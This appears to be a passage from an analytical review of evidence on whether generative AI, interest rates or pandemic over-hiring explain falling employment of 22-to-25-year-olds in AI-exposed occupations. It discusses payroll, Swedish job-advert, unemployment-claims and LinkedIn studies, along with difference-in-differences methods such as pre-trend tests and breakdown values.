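Among the youngest workers, only automation is associated with lower employment, and the association weakens at each older age. Later releases of the index, from September 2025 to April 2026, give a similar figure for ages 22 to 25, −8.4. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this pattern their most direct evidence on mechanism and argue that interest rates, education or remote work would not naturally produce it.

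That claim is too strong for education. The regression includes only the three measures of AI use. It does not control for college share, the one control that halves the main estimate. Automated use may be more common in occupations where other factors reduced hiring of young graduates.

The direction of causation is also uncertain, because the index measures use in 2025 and 2026, after most of the employment change. A team that stopped replacing its juniors in 2023 might later hand their tasks to Claude, in which case automation would be a result of having fewer juniors rather than the cause.

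The evidence that assistive use protects jobs is weaker. For the youngest workers, the coefficient on complementary use is small and statistically insignificant, and it turns slightly negative in the later releases. Only workers over 40 show a gain. Young workers' employment appears to have fallen where people delegate tasks to AI, while assistive use appears to have made no clear difference.

Comparing states is a rougher version of the same test. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19 percent in the states with the highest Claude use per worker, and fell least in the states with the lowest use. But Claude use is probably highest in states with large technology sectors, where the post-pandemic correction in hiring was also sharpest.

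### The codified-knowledge hypothesis

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI would hurt beginners more than experienced workers because of the difference between codified and tacit knowledge. On this view, the tasks that once justified hiring juniors are the easiest to automate because they are easy to specify and check.

The November 2025 version includes two other mechanisms that could reduce entry-level hiring. AI may let an experienced worker supervise more work alone. Firms may also be reluctant to train beginners who can then leave for another employer, especially if the beginners' output no longer helps pay for the training.

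To test the knowledge hypothesis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had a language model rate 7,514 job titles, based on their descriptions, from 1 to 10 for codified knowledge and separately for tacit knowledge. They averaged the ratings by occupation and classified each occupation as high or low on each scale. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations high in codified knowledge, while employment of older workers grew faster in those high in tacit knowledge.

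The result for codified knowledge adds little to the main finding. The instructions to the model define codified knowledge as what education, textbooks or written procedures can teach, so a high rating means nearly the same as the job needing a degree. Once Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for college share, this result is no longer significant. The tacit result for experienced workers holds up under the same control, so it is stronger evidence, but it is about who gains and doesn't explain why young people lose.

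### No visible effect on pay

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that growth in inflation-adjusted base salaries differed little by age or AI exposure, although one would expect falling demand for a kind of worker to lower pay as well as employment.

Average pay could mislead, because when a firm stops hiring beginners, its remaining staff are more experienced and better paid, so the average goes up even if nobody gets a rise. The study therefore also looked separately at people who stayed with one employer and at new hires. Stayers' pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, but not only for young workers. Starting pay for young hires was not obviously related to exposure. Both differences are small compared with the roughly 20-point gap in employment.

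The data cover base salary but not bonuses, shares, commissions or overtime. These are largest in the well-paid occupations most exposed to AI, so an employer could have cut a young analyst's total pay without the cut appearing in the data.

Flat pay does little to distinguish the two explanations, since employers rarely cut salaries quickly, whatever caused demand to fall. It does, however, weaken the idea that young people turned away from these jobs, because a shortage of applicants should have raised starting pay. Software developers are a partial exception. After ChatGPT's release, pay grew somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older ones. The difference later shrank, and it may have arisen only because firms stopped hiring their lowest-paid engineers.

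By contrast, in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) report slower real wage growth in occupations that use Claude heavily, but no effect on employment. Their employment result is not specific to young workers. People under 26 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so a loss confined to them could easily go undetected in a total for all ages.

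### Monthly figures since June 2026

Stanford and ADP now update the main results every month on the Canaries Dashboard, part of Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). The dashboard uses firms with five years of continuous records, and the five-year window moves forward each month, so the set of firms changes slightly between updates.

Richardson reported in *Canaries Dashboard*, ADP's monthly note, that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in jobs highly exposed to AI was 3 percent lower in July 2026 than a year earlier. Employment in this group had fallen year over year in every month since October 2023, a total of 34 months. The June decline was 4.3 percent. In both months, employment of the same age group in the least exposed jobs was flat.

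Over the whole period since late 2022, growth in less exposed jobs produced nearly half of the gap. But in the latest year, on these figures, the least exposed jobs added no young workers, and the gap widened only because exposed jobs kept losing them.

The dashboard also shows that since ChatGPT's release, employment of women aged 22 to 25 has shrunk by 4.5 percent a year in the most exposed fifth of occupations and grown by 1.3 percent a year in the least exposed, a difference of 5.8 points. For men of the same age, it has shrunk by 2.5 percent a year and grown by 2.7 percent, a difference of 5.2 points. Exposure is therefore associated with a similar loss for both. Young women have done worse in the sample partly because more of them work in the most exposed fifth and partly because their employment growth was lower at every level of exposure.

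If the hiring shortfall is constant, the gap should stop widening by the start of 2027. The smaller fall in July would fit the start of this levelling off, but one month of data from a changing set of firms is weak evidence. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's update of 21 October 2026 reports that the declines for young workers in exposed occupations are still deepening, with weaker signs of the same pattern among workers up to age 34.

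## Using timing to separate interest rates from AI

The Stanford payroll study measures the decline in young workers' employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. By then the Federal Reserve had been raising interest rates for eight months, so economists have tried to separate the two causes by timing. If higher interest rates reduced hiring in AI-exposed occupations, the fall should begin in spring 2022, whereas a fall caused by generative AI should not begin before December.

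The timing of the fall in postings can more easily rule out AI as the cause than show that AI was responsible. The Fed kept raising interest rates until July 2023, so a fall that began after ChatGPT's release could come from either AI or higher rates.

### The case that rates came first

Iscenko and Curto Millet base their argument on the spring of 2022, when postings for the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked just as the Fed began raising interest rates. The Fed went on to raise its rate by more than 5 percentage points, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI*.

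Iscenko and Curto Millet expect high interest rates to hurt AI-exposed occupations most because of the sectors these workers are in. About 38 percent of workers in the most exposed fifth are in information, finance and insurance, or professional and technical services, which they count among the sectors most sensitive to the cost of capital. Less than 2 percent of workers in the least exposed fifth are in these sectors. But construction also depends on borrowing, and construction labourers are in the least exposed fifth, so it isn't obvious which group high rates should hurt more.

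Postings in AI-exposed occupations fell further than others in early 2020, which shows that hiring in these occupations can drop more than elsewhere without AI being the cause. That fall is poor evidence about interest rates, though, because the Fed was cutting its rate to almost zero at the time.

*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares young with older workers, in exposed and other industries, during the 2001 and 2008–09 recessions and their aftermaths. It finds triple differences similar to the recent one, although hires and departures contributed to them differently. A downturn can apparently produce the same overall pattern without generative AI.

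The timing in the New York Fed's posting data fits neither explanation well. Audoly and colleagues find that postings for occupations more and less exposed to AI began to diverge before 2022, ahead of both the first rate rise and ChatGPT's release. The gap shows no clear break after the release, and it stops widening after 2023. Higher rates may have added to a divergence that something else had started.

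The apparent start of the downturn also depends on which outcome is measured. Unemployment among 20-to-24-year-olds reached a 54-year low of 5.5 percent in spring 2023, according to Axios, then rose to 8.2 percent by December 2025. Unemployment alone would date the downturn to the months after ChatGPT's release, a year after postings peaked.

### When companies could have used AI

Iscenko and Curto Millet also argue that AI came too late to have started the fall in young people's employment, which was already under way when the business versions of ChatGPT's technology arrived during 2023. Before March 2023, programmers building on OpenAI's technology had to use older, weaker models. Models at the time also often made things up, which would have put off cautious employers.

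Large US businesses adopted AI slowly. In the last quarter of 2023, fewer than 6 percent of businesses with at least 250 employees told the Census Bureau that they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. By the third quarter of 2025, the share had risen to 12 percent.

These figures make it hard to attribute the whole payroll gap to AI. If adopters employed 12 percent of all young workers in exposed jobs, cutting all of them would have lowered the total by 12 percent, but the gap was already 15 percent in July 2025.

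AI could still account for most of the gap despite low adoption in the Census data. Firms that have adopted AI probably employ more than their share of programmers and analysts, and the Census question misses people who use a chatbot at work without their employer having adopted it. Surveys that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite put adoption among US workers at close to 50 percent. If AI does account for most of the gap, its influence must have reached well beyond the firms that officially use it.

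### The Swedish test

Sweden offers a cleaner version of the timing test because Lodefalk and colleagues gave each event its own term in one regression. The Riksbank made its first rise seven months before ChatGPT's release. They grouped their 4.6 million Platsbanken adverts by occupation and month, and estimated:

ln(adverts in occupation i, month t) = A(i) + M(t) + b₁ × RateRise(t) × High(i) + b₂ × ChatGPT(t) × High(i) + error

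A and M are occupation and month fixed effects. High is 1 for the quarter of occupations most exposed to generative AI and 0 for the rest. RateRise is 1 from April 2022 onwards, and ChatGPT is 1 from December 2022 onwards. The coefficient b₁ measures how much more adverts fell in the most exposed occupations than in the rest once rates began to rise, and b₂ measures any further relative fall after ChatGPT's release.

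Lodefalk and colleagues estimate b₁ at −0.127, meaning exposed occupations lost about 12 percent of their adverts relative to others after the rate rise. Their estimate of b₂ is −0.062, an additional loss of about 6 percent, but it is not statistically significant (p = 0.11). They conclude that the decline in adverts follows interest rates more closely than AI.

The second estimate is too imprecise to show that AI had no effect. Its 95 percent range runs from a fall of about 13 percent to a rise of about 1 percent.

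The result also depends on which occupations count as exposed. The main estimates use the DAIOE index, which scores Swedish occupations by matching them with the abilities that AI systems show on benchmarks. Lodefalk and colleagues repeated the analysis with Eloundou and co-authors' β score, which most US studies use. They could match it to 341 of their 369 occupations.

| Controls | DAIOE: rate rise (b₁) | DAIOE: ChatGPT (b₂) | β score: rate rise (b₁) | β score: ChatGPT (b₂) |
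|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation and month | −0.127* | −0.062 | −0.022 | −0.096* |
| Plus a separate time trend for exposed occupations | −0.068 | +0.018 | +0.029 | −0.028 |
| Occupation, and broad occupation group by month | −0.039 | −0.032 | +0.037 | −0.066 |

\* Statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

When exposure is measured with the β score instead of DAIOE, almost all of the effect shifts from the rate rise to the release of ChatGPT. The two measures put 85 percent of occupations in the same exposure quartile, so the other 15 percent and the few unmatched occupations are enough to change the result. Lodefalk and colleagues suggest that DAIOE covers a wider range of AI, including image generation and systems older than ChatGPT, while the β score concentrates on language models. That may be right, but whether the timing points to interest rates or AI still depends on which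 index is used.

The bottom row of the table compares exposed occupations only with others in the same broad group, such as professionals with other professionals. In this comparison, neither the rate rise nor ChatGPT's release has a significant effect with either measure, so the rate-rise estimate is no more robust than the ChatGPT one. Adverts for exposed and less exposed occupations had also not moved in parallel before either event.

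Another of their checks seems to conflict with the main result. They measured each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates by the change in its adverts between January–March 2022 and May–November 2022, after the rate rise but before ChatGPT. This sensitivity has almost no correlation with AI exposure (r = 0.035), which they take as a sign that interest rates and AI work through separate channels. But if exposed occupations did not lose more adverts than others when rates rose, it is hard to see why b₁ should be −0.127.

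The regression and the sensitivity check probably give different results because they use different baselines. The regression compares the months after April 2022 with the average of all earlier months back to January 2020, while the sensitivity check compares them with only the three months before the rate rise. Some of the relative fall in adverts for AI-exposed jobs may therefore have happened during the pandemic recovery, before the Riksbank raised rates. Seasonal recruitment could also explain part of the difference.

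The ChatGPT term, b₂, can also pick up the effect of interest rates, because the Riksbank kept raising its rate until September 2023, when it reached 4 percent. The term is also an average over the 39 months from December 2022 to February 2026, during which AI improved a great deal. If AI had no effect until January 2025 and then cut adverts for AI-exposed jobs by 15 percent, the average would be about −0.058, almost the same as the estimate. However, the paper's month-by-month estimates show no clear break after ChatGPT's release, which makes such a large late drop less likely.

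### Whether exposed jobs are more sensitive to interest rates

Interest rates can explain the payroll gap only if they hurt AI-exposed occupations more than others. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied to critics in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that rates hurt exposed occupations less on average. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to interest rates and has little exposure to AI.

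Both sides rely on *The heterogeneous impact of monetary policy on the US labor market* (Zens, Böck and Zörner, 2020), which estimated how a change in interest rates affects unemployment in 32 groups of occupations. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the paper's finding that people with easily automated tasks suffer more when rates rise. But because the paper dates from 2020, "easily automated" cannot refer to tasks suited to today's chatbots.

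Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a correlation of about −0.33 between an occupation's AI exposure and its estimated sensitivity to interest rates. Controlling for that sensitivity in their main comparison of workers aged 22 to 25 reduced the gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 17.9 to 17.8 points. In their larger set of firms, the gap shrank a little more, from 19.3 to 17.4 points. The gap also appears when they split occupations at the median sensitivity.

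This would be close to decisive if the score measured the right thing, but it may miss how the 2022 interest-rate rises affected office work. The score is based on rate changes before 2020, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that it mostly reflects effects on industries that make goods. It also cannot distinguish between occupations within a group or account for age.

Zens and colleagues also measured unemployment, which is a poor measure of a hiring freeze. Statistics usually classify unemployed people by the occupation of their last job, so a graduate who has never worked isn't counted in any occupation. An occupation that stopped recruiting graduates but kept its existing workers would therefore look insensitive to interest rates.

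In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion using US unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025. They calculated the chance that a worker in each broad occupation group was claiming benefits, by state and month. This risk is normally 20 to 80 percent lower in AI-exposed occupations than in unexposed ones. The gap began to shrink in early 2022, and in some quarters since 2023 it has disappeared.

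The researchers then tested which date fits best. A model with a term for AI-exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release shows a large and highly statistically significant effect. When the model also lets the effect of the Fed's interest rate vary with AI exposure, the ChatGPT term adds almost nothing and is no longer significant.

This shows that November 2022 is a bad starting date, but it is weaker evidence that interest rates were the cause. There is only one national interest rate, which rose through 2022 and 2023 and stayed high, so anything else that arrived in early 2022 and persisted would fit the data about as well. Frank and colleagues say they cannot tell which of several forces was responsible. Their main measure also covers people who lost jobs, while most of the payroll gap comes from young people whom firms never hired.

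### The later start within firms

In the February reply, Brynjolfsson and colleagues made an important concession about timing after re-examining estimates that include a separate fixed effect for each firm in each month. These fixed effects remove anything that changes hiring equally across a firm's jobs. If a bank responds to higher interest rates by cutting all recruitment by a tenth, for example, the estimates exclude that cut and reflect only differences between the bank's jobs that are more and less exposed to AI.

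With this control, the relative decline among AI-exposed 22-to-25-year-olds becomes significant only in 2024, rather than appearing from late 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that factors other than AI caused at least part of the earlier losses. The later decline had reached about 16 percent by October 2025 and showed no sign of reversing.

A 2024 start to the decline answers much of the objection that it came too early for AI to have caused it. By then companies could buy ChatGPT Enterprise, and the Fed had stopped raising rates. But the control does not remove every effect of interest rates. If a bank stops hiring trainee analysts but keeps hiring cleaners, the difference stays in the estimate whether high interest rates or AI caused it.

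Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found in their August revision that these estimates were sensitive to how the data were processed, so 2024 is only a reasonable guess at when a distinct effect began.

The gap kept widening after interest rates peaked, but a constant shortfall in hiring would widen it for four years anyway. Interest rates do not easily explain why hiring in AI-exposed occupations stayed so low, relative to other work, after the Fed began cutting rates.

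### Pandemic over-hiring and the tax on research costs

Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Postings for software developers peaked in early 2022 and fell steeply, which Frank and colleagues regard as more like the end of a hiring bubble than automation. Because developers are rated among the occupations most exposed to AI, the drop could be mistaken for an effect of AI.

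Brynjolfsson and colleagues test this by excluding the technology sector in two ways. Each time, they measure the employment gap at ages 22 to 25 between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI.

| Sample | Gap |
|---|---|
| All firms and occupations | −19.3 points |
| Without computer occupations | −19.0 points |
| Without firms in information or computer systems design | −16.6 points |

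Technology firms account for perhaps a seventh of the gap. Most of it remains without them because the most exposed fifth of occupations also includes customer service staff, accountants, receptionists and bank tellers. The Swedish estimates also barely change when computing occupations are excluded, at −0.129 for the rate rise and −0.066 for ChatGPT.

Excluding computer occupations or technology firms doesn't show whether other employers of office workers also over-hired. Banks and consultancies remain in the payroll sample, and no row of the table excludes both groups at once. A general boom and bust in office hiring would still show up under either exclusion.

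The US tax change raised the cost of employing developers at almost the same time. From the 2022 tax year, Section 174 made firms spread domestic research costs, including software developers' pay, over five years instead of deducting them at once. A firm with $1.2 million in revenue and $1 million in developer salaries makes a profit of $200,000. Under the old rule it paid 21 percent of that, or $42,000. If it can deduct only a fifth of the salaries in the first year, its taxable profit is $1 million and its tax is $210,000, more than its actual profit.

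A small software company could well stop hiring because of the extra tax. But the extra tax shrinks as deductions from earlier years accumulate, and a firm with a steady payroll deducts the full amount again after about five years. Congress also restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in July 2025, yet the payroll gap widened from 15 to 19 percent over the following eleven months.

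The tax change also did not change the cost of customer service staff, and it applied to developers of every age, yet employers kept adding older ones. It may have contributed to the collapse in software postings in 2022 and 2023. Frank and colleagues list it among the possible causes but know of no peer-reviewed estimate of its effect on employment.

### Whether firms cut hiring in anticipation

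The release dates of business AI tools matter less if managers stopped recruiting because of what they expected AI to do. In that case, AI could have affected hiring from December 2022, before ChatGPT Enterprise was released and long before most large firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI.

An IT services firm in the Boston district said it had paused hiring while it considered using AI instead, and companies in the Cleveland district were using technology to limit hiring. Both examples come from the Beige Book, the Fed's collection of reports from local businesses, which Axios quotes. The same Beige Book describes AI's effect on employment as limited so far, with larger effects expected in later years. German managers surveyed by Rost and Stephany also expected to hire fewer beginners because of AI.

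However, Frank and colleagues describe a randomised study in which researchers showed employers evidence of what AI can do. The employers had underestimated how much office work AI could automate. They raised their estimates but did not change their hiring plans to match. They expected higher productivity, new kinds of jobs and more training.

Employers' expectations about AI cannot explain the first fall. Few employers in March 2022 can have been planning around a chatbot that nobody outside OpenAI had seen. GitHub Copilot became publicly available only in June 2022, and even immediate adoption by programmers would not explain why unemployment risk rose around the same time in office administration, architecture and engineering. Frank and colleagues add that if employers had acted early on their expectations, conditions should have kept worsening as AI spread. In their data, unemployment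 risk in exposed occupations levelled off after ChatGPT's release.

The levelling off in benefit claims is less informative about young workers, because people who never found a first job rarely appear in the claims. It remains plausible that firms hired fewer young workers in anticipation of AI during the months between ChatGPT's release and the arrival of business tools. This is very hard to test, because a firm posts fewer jobs whether it pauses hiring over AI or over interest rates.

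The launch of Claude Code 2.0 in September 2025 is a better date than ChatGPT's release for separating the effects of AI from those of high interest rates, because the Fed did not raise rates between July 2023 and September 2026. AI has also improved continuously, so ChatGPT's release marks a jump in public attention more than in ability, and tools that could finish long tasks came much later.

Borri and colleagues found that non-senior adverts grew more slowly at exposed firms after that launch. The same slowdown appears in adverts labelled junior and in those asking for at most one year's experience, so it was not limited to jobs for people with several years' experience. Adverts asking for six years or more showed no significant change. Rising interest rates cannot have produced that difference, but the study measures exposure indirectly, which leaves room for other causes.

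## Testing whether the groups moved in parallel before ChatGPT

Every comparison of more and less AI-exposed occupations assumes parallel trends, meaning that the two groups would have moved alike after November 2022 if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Researchers cannot observe what would have happened, so they check whether the groups moved alike beforehand. In most of the data on junior work, they did not. This earlier divergence, called a pre-trend, does not rule out an effect of AI, but some of the later gap might have opened anyway, and it is hard to estimate how much.

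### Reading an event-study chart

Each point on an event-study chart shows how much the gap between two groups differs from the gap in a base period, for which the estimate is zero by definition. Roth, an economist at Brown University, teaches the method with a study of Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes, which some states expanded in 2014. Each estimate shows how much the gap in insurance coverage between the expanding states and the rest differs from the gap in 2013. Estimates that stay near zero before 2014 and rise afterwards would suggest that the expansion increased coverage.

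Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, split each estimate into two parts:

estimate = effect of the event + difference in trends

ChatGPT has no effect before its release, so the early estimates show only the difference in trends between the groups. The later estimates show only the sum of that difference and ChatGPT's effect. Researchers can therefore use the early estimates to judge the later ones only if they assume something about how the differences in trends before and after the release are related.

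An unusual base period shifts every other estimate. Lodefalk and colleagues use February 2020 as the base for Swedish job adverts. If exposed occupations had 5 percent more adverts than normal that month, every later estimate would be about 5 percent too low.

### What a joint test can settle

Lodefalk and colleagues have 26 monthly estimates from before the Riksbank's first rate rise. Checking each one separately at the 5 percent level would give at least one false alarm about 74 percent of the time, even if the groups moved in parallel and the estimates were independent. A joint test avoids this by asking whether all the early estimates could be zero at once. If they are independent, the test statistic is simply:

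sum of (estimate ÷ standard error)²

If the trends were parallel, the statistic for 26 estimates would average 26 and exceed 38.9 only one time in twenty. For the Swedish adverts it is 107.1. Grouping the months into quarters gives 52.8, against a corresponding threshold of 15.5, so monthly noise does not explain the result. Exposed and less exposed occupations moved differently before the rate rise and before ChatGPT.

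A study can pass this test and still mistake an existing trend for an effect of AI. Suppose employment in exposed occupations falls by 1 point every six months relative to other occupations, for reasons unrelated to AI, and each estimate has a standard error of 3 points. In the two years before the base period, the estimates would be about +4, +3, +2 and +1. The joint statistic is 3.3, well below the threshold of 9.5, so the test does not detect the trend. Three years after the base period, the same trend produces an estimate of −6 points, which is twice the standard error and would count as a significant effect of AI.

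A failed test is also inconclusive, because it may reflect a difference that ended before ChatGPT's release, and in very large datasets it can detect differences too small to matter. Lodefalk and colleagues' Swedish employment records fail the test for every age group. Among workers aged 22 to 30, employment in exposed occupations had been rising relative to other occupations, so extending that trend would make the later decline look larger. But the earlier movements were about as large as the average change after ChatGPT's release, which makes that average hard to trust.

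### The extra condition for exposure scores

Most occupations are exposed to AI to some degree, so few can serve as an untreated group the way states that did not expand Medicaid can. *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment* (Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna, 2021) shows that comparing more exposed with less exposed groups requires a further condition, called strong parallel trends. The groups must not only have moved in parallel without AI but also respond alike to the same amount of it.

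Tests of earlier trends cannot detect whether two occupations would respond differently to the same exposure to AI, because neither had any AI to respond to before ChatGPT. Suppose AI cuts junior jobs by 2 percent in an occupation with an exposure score of 0.3 and by 10 percent in one scoring 0.6. If customers in the second occupation readily accept automated work, AI might have cut its junior jobs by 7 percent even at a score of 0.3. The extra exposure would then account for only 3 points of the 8-point difference, and the other 5 would come from the difference between the occupations.

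This problem affects the Stanford payroll comparison less than it affects most others. Most jobs in its least exposed fifth score close to zero for exposure, so it compares exposed occupations with nearly unexposed ones. Lodefalk and colleagues compare the most exposed quarter of occupations with all the rest, many of which are partly exposed. If AI also reduced recruitment in those partly exposed occupations, the Swedish estimates understate its effect.

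### The pandemic swing in the payroll data

Brynjolfsson and colleagues can trace the payroll gap for 22-to-25-year-olds, between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, back to 2018.

| Date | Relative position of the most exposed fifth |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 0 (baseline) |
| Mid-2020 | about +13 points |
| November 2022 | about 0 |
| June 2026 | about −17 points |

The total fall from the peak is about 30 points. The first 13 reverse the pandemic gain, and the other 17 put young workers in exposed jobs below their pre-pandemic level.

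Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a return to normal would have stopped at the baseline. The gap reached the baseline in late 2022 and then kept falling for more than three years, including while interest rates stabilised and then came down. This is good evidence against the claim that the whole decline is a pandemic boom unwinding, but weaker evidence that AI caused the part below the baseline.

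The baseline covers only two years, and exposed jobs may already have been losing young workers slowly. A steady loss of about 2.3 points a year from the start of 2019 would add up to the full 17 points by June 2026. Over 2018 and 2019, a loss at that rate would total less than 5 points, which could be hard to see. In that case, the gap was back at the baseline in November 2022 only because what remained of the pandemic gain happened to offset about 9 points of slow decline.

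The 13-point rise probably came largely from job losses among workers less exposed to AI, and much of the later fall from their recovery, because the pandemic hit cleaners and labourers harder than office workers. Technology and other office employers then hired heavily in 2021 and early 2022. Both groups could still have been far from normal in November 2022 even if the gap between them was back at zero.

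Firms that hired too many graduates during the boom might also recruit fewer than usual until the surplus had moved on, which would push the youngest group below its baseline. But the extra graduates would by then be in their late twenties, so the 26-to-30 group in exposed jobs should have grown. The payroll data show no such growth relative to the least exposed jobs.

A constant shortfall in hiring would widen the gap for four years, so the length of the decline is weaker evidence than it seems. Something other than a return to normal must have kept hiring low, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest AI, remote work and disrupted pandemic schooling as possible causes.

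### Frank and colleagues on the decline before ChatGPT

Frank and colleagues use unemployment claims, LinkedIn profiles and university syllabuses to argue that exposed jobs were deteriorating before ChatGPT, and that its release is therefore a poor natural experiment. They define unemployment risk as the chance that a worker is claiming benefits. To estimate it for an occupation, they count claimants in one week of each month and multiply by four to approximate a monthly total. They then divide that total by the sum of the total and the number of people employed in the occupation.

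| Occupation group | Exposure | Risk, 2015–19 | Risk, 2022 | Risk, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 0.74 | 3.8% | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| Office support | 0.60 | 3.3% | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| Business and finance | 0.52 | 3.1% | 1.9% | 2.7% |
| Construction | 0.07 | 11.8% | 8.4% | 8.8% |

Risk was unusually low in early 2022, when it began to rise. In office support and in business and finance, it returned to its pre-pandemic level or stayed below it. Only computing ended clearly above that level. In most of these occupations, the rise looks like the return to normal that Brynjolfsson and colleagues reject as an explanation for young workers.

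Comparing computing with construction gives a different result, because construction workers' risk stayed a quarter below its earlier level. Computing workers had 33 percent of construction workers' risk in 2015–19, 29 percent in 2022 and 52 percent in 2023–25. On these averages, computing workers lost about a third of their relative advantage after 2022, though yearly figures cannot show the month the change began.

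Frank and colleagues dated the change by splitting occupations into fifths by exposure and using an algorithm to find the months when each group's average risk shifted. Risk shifted in all five groups in April 2020, April 2021 and April 2022. It also shifted in the three most exposed groups between April and June 2023, after ChatGPT's release, but Frank and colleagues report that it then flattened or fell.

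This test dates events less precisely than it seems to. Frank and colleagues required their algorithm to leave at least twelve months between shifts, and most of the shifts it found from April 2020 onwards are exactly twelve months apart. Because it placed one in April 2022, it could not place another before April 2023, so it could not have found a separate change when ChatGPT was released in November 2022. The April 2022 shift also appears in the least exposed occupations, so it is not evidence of a change specific to exposed work.

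Frank and colleagues' interest-rate model implies that a fully exposed occupation has 66 percent less unemployment risk than an unexposed one when the Fed's rate is zero, but only 19 percent less when it is 5 percent. No real group is fully exposed or fully unexposed. Between computing and construction, the model implies that the gap shrinks from about 51 percent to about 13 percent over the same rise in rates, which is enough to account for the observed narrowing without AI. But the Fed's rate was above 3 percent in only two months before ChatGPT's release, so the data include almost no period when rates were high and ChatGPT was not yet available. Frank and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that for the same reason no study that dates AI's effect from November 2022 can separate it from the effect of higher rates.

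The claims data also have gaps. California reported no claimants in computing in 48 of the 70 months from January 2020 to October 2025, and it is one of the few states where unemployment risk in computing rose after ChatGPT's release. Leaving out California and three other states with poor records does not change the national timing. The timing also stays the same when Frank and colleagues replace the exposure score with one based on people's use of Claude.

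### Graduates entering exposed jobs

To cover the first-time job seekers whom the claims miss, Frank and colleagues also use 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. For each graduating class, they measure how well it does at getting exposed jobs:

score = 100 × (class's share of exposed job starts − its share of all job starts) ÷ its share of all job starts

A class that accounts for 10 percent of all job starts but 9 percent of starts in the most exposed tenth of jobs scores −10. The classes of 2013 to 2020 followed nearly identical paths. In the first four months after graduating, they took a larger share of exposed jobs than of jobs overall, and this advantage faded after about six months. The classes of 2021 and 2022 did significantly worse in exposed jobs than earlier classes, and their shortfall began before ChatGPT's release. In the least exposed jobs, they did about as well as earlier classes.

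This is the most direct evidence that entry into exposed work weakened before ChatGPT. But the same classes also got a smaller share of well-paid jobs, and the pattern is, if anything, clearer by salary than by AI exposure. Neither pattern changed sharply when ChatGPT was released. Frank and colleagues conclude that the whole market for new graduates was weakening, which fits the finding that controlling for education halves the payroll gap.

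The LinkedIn and ADP data may show the same decline at different stages. The LinkedIn score is based on new hires and the ADP gap on total employment, so fewer graduates entering exposed jobs in 2021 and 2022 would push the number of young workers below its baseline only later. But ADP's own hiring rates don't fit this explanation, because the gap in those rates between more and less exposed young workers opened only after 2022. The LinkedIn data cover only graduates, which may explain some of the difference.

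The LinkedIn data also show an apparent break after ChatGPT's release that comes from observing recent graduates for less time. In the full sample, graduates of 2023 and 2024 who went into exposed jobs took longer to find work than their classmates, whereas earlier graduates in exposed jobs had been quicker. The data end in December 2024, so Frank and colleagues had less time to observe the recent classes. When they counted only jobs found within twelve months of graduation for every class, the 2023 graduates in exposed jobs were still quicker than their classmates, and the reversal disappeared.

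The syllabuses show how much of a graduate's course covered tasks that language models can do. After ChatGPT's release, graduates whose courses covered more of these tasks found work somewhat sooner, and earned more if they went into highly exposed occupations. This suggests that employers still valued these skills, though the effects are small and students choose their own courses. In the same analysis, the extra pay associated with a more exposed first job fell by about 70 percent after ChatGPT's release, as it would if AI were reducing demand. But Frank and colleagues split the data at that release without letting the effect of interest rates vary with exposure, so their own objection applies to this result. The salaries are also Revelio's estimates, not reported pay.

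### How large a deviation the Swedish result can survive

Rambachan and Roth replace the choice between passing and failing with a measure of how wrong the parallel-trends assumption would have to be to overturn a result. Their method allows the groups to diverge after the event for reasons unrelated to it, but only up to a multiple M of the largest divergence before it. Researchers then take these steps:

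1. They find the largest earlier deviation from parallel trends.
2. They choose a value of M and allow later deviations of up to M times that size, in either direction.
3. They widen the confidence interval to include every effect consistent with such deviations.
4. They raise M until the interval includes zero. This value of M is the breakdown value.

At M = 0, the method assumes exact parallel trends. At M = 1, later deviations from parallel trends can be as large as the largest earlier one. *Honest DiD Sensitivity Analysis*, the guide to the moderndid software package for these methods, calls M = 1 a natural benchmark.

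Lodefalk and colleagues applied the method to their Swedish adverts. After ChatGPT's release, the average estimate for exposed occupations is −0.169 in logs (standard error 0.059), or about 16 percent fewer adverts relative to other occupations. Under exact parallel trends, the 95 percent interval runs from −0.285 to −0.053. The breakdown value is 0.25, so the estimate can no longer be distinguished from zero once deviations from parallel trends after the release reach a quarter of the largest deviation before it.

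A simplified calculation shows how this happens by setting the largest earlier deviation at 0.22, a figure invented to reproduce the breakdown value, and widening the interval by the deviation each M allows.

| M | Allowed later deviation | Interval for the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.285 to −0.053 |
| 0.1 | 0.022 | −0.307 to −0.031 |
| 0.25 | 0.055 | −0.340 to +0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.110 | −0.395 to +0.057 |
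| 1 | 0.220 | −0.505 to +0.167 |

The full method also accounts for uncertainty in measuring the earlier deviations. A breakdown value of 0.25 is low. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences* (2022), a survey of these methods, shows how to report such a result using the Medicaid expansion, whose effect on insurance would hold unless later deviations could be up to twice the largest earlier one.

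Even if the Swedish estimate were robust, it would not isolate the effect of AI. The −0.169 measures the change since February 2020, so it includes any relative fall that came with the Riksbank's rate rises. The separate ChatGPT estimate is smaller, at −0.062, and was not statistically significant.

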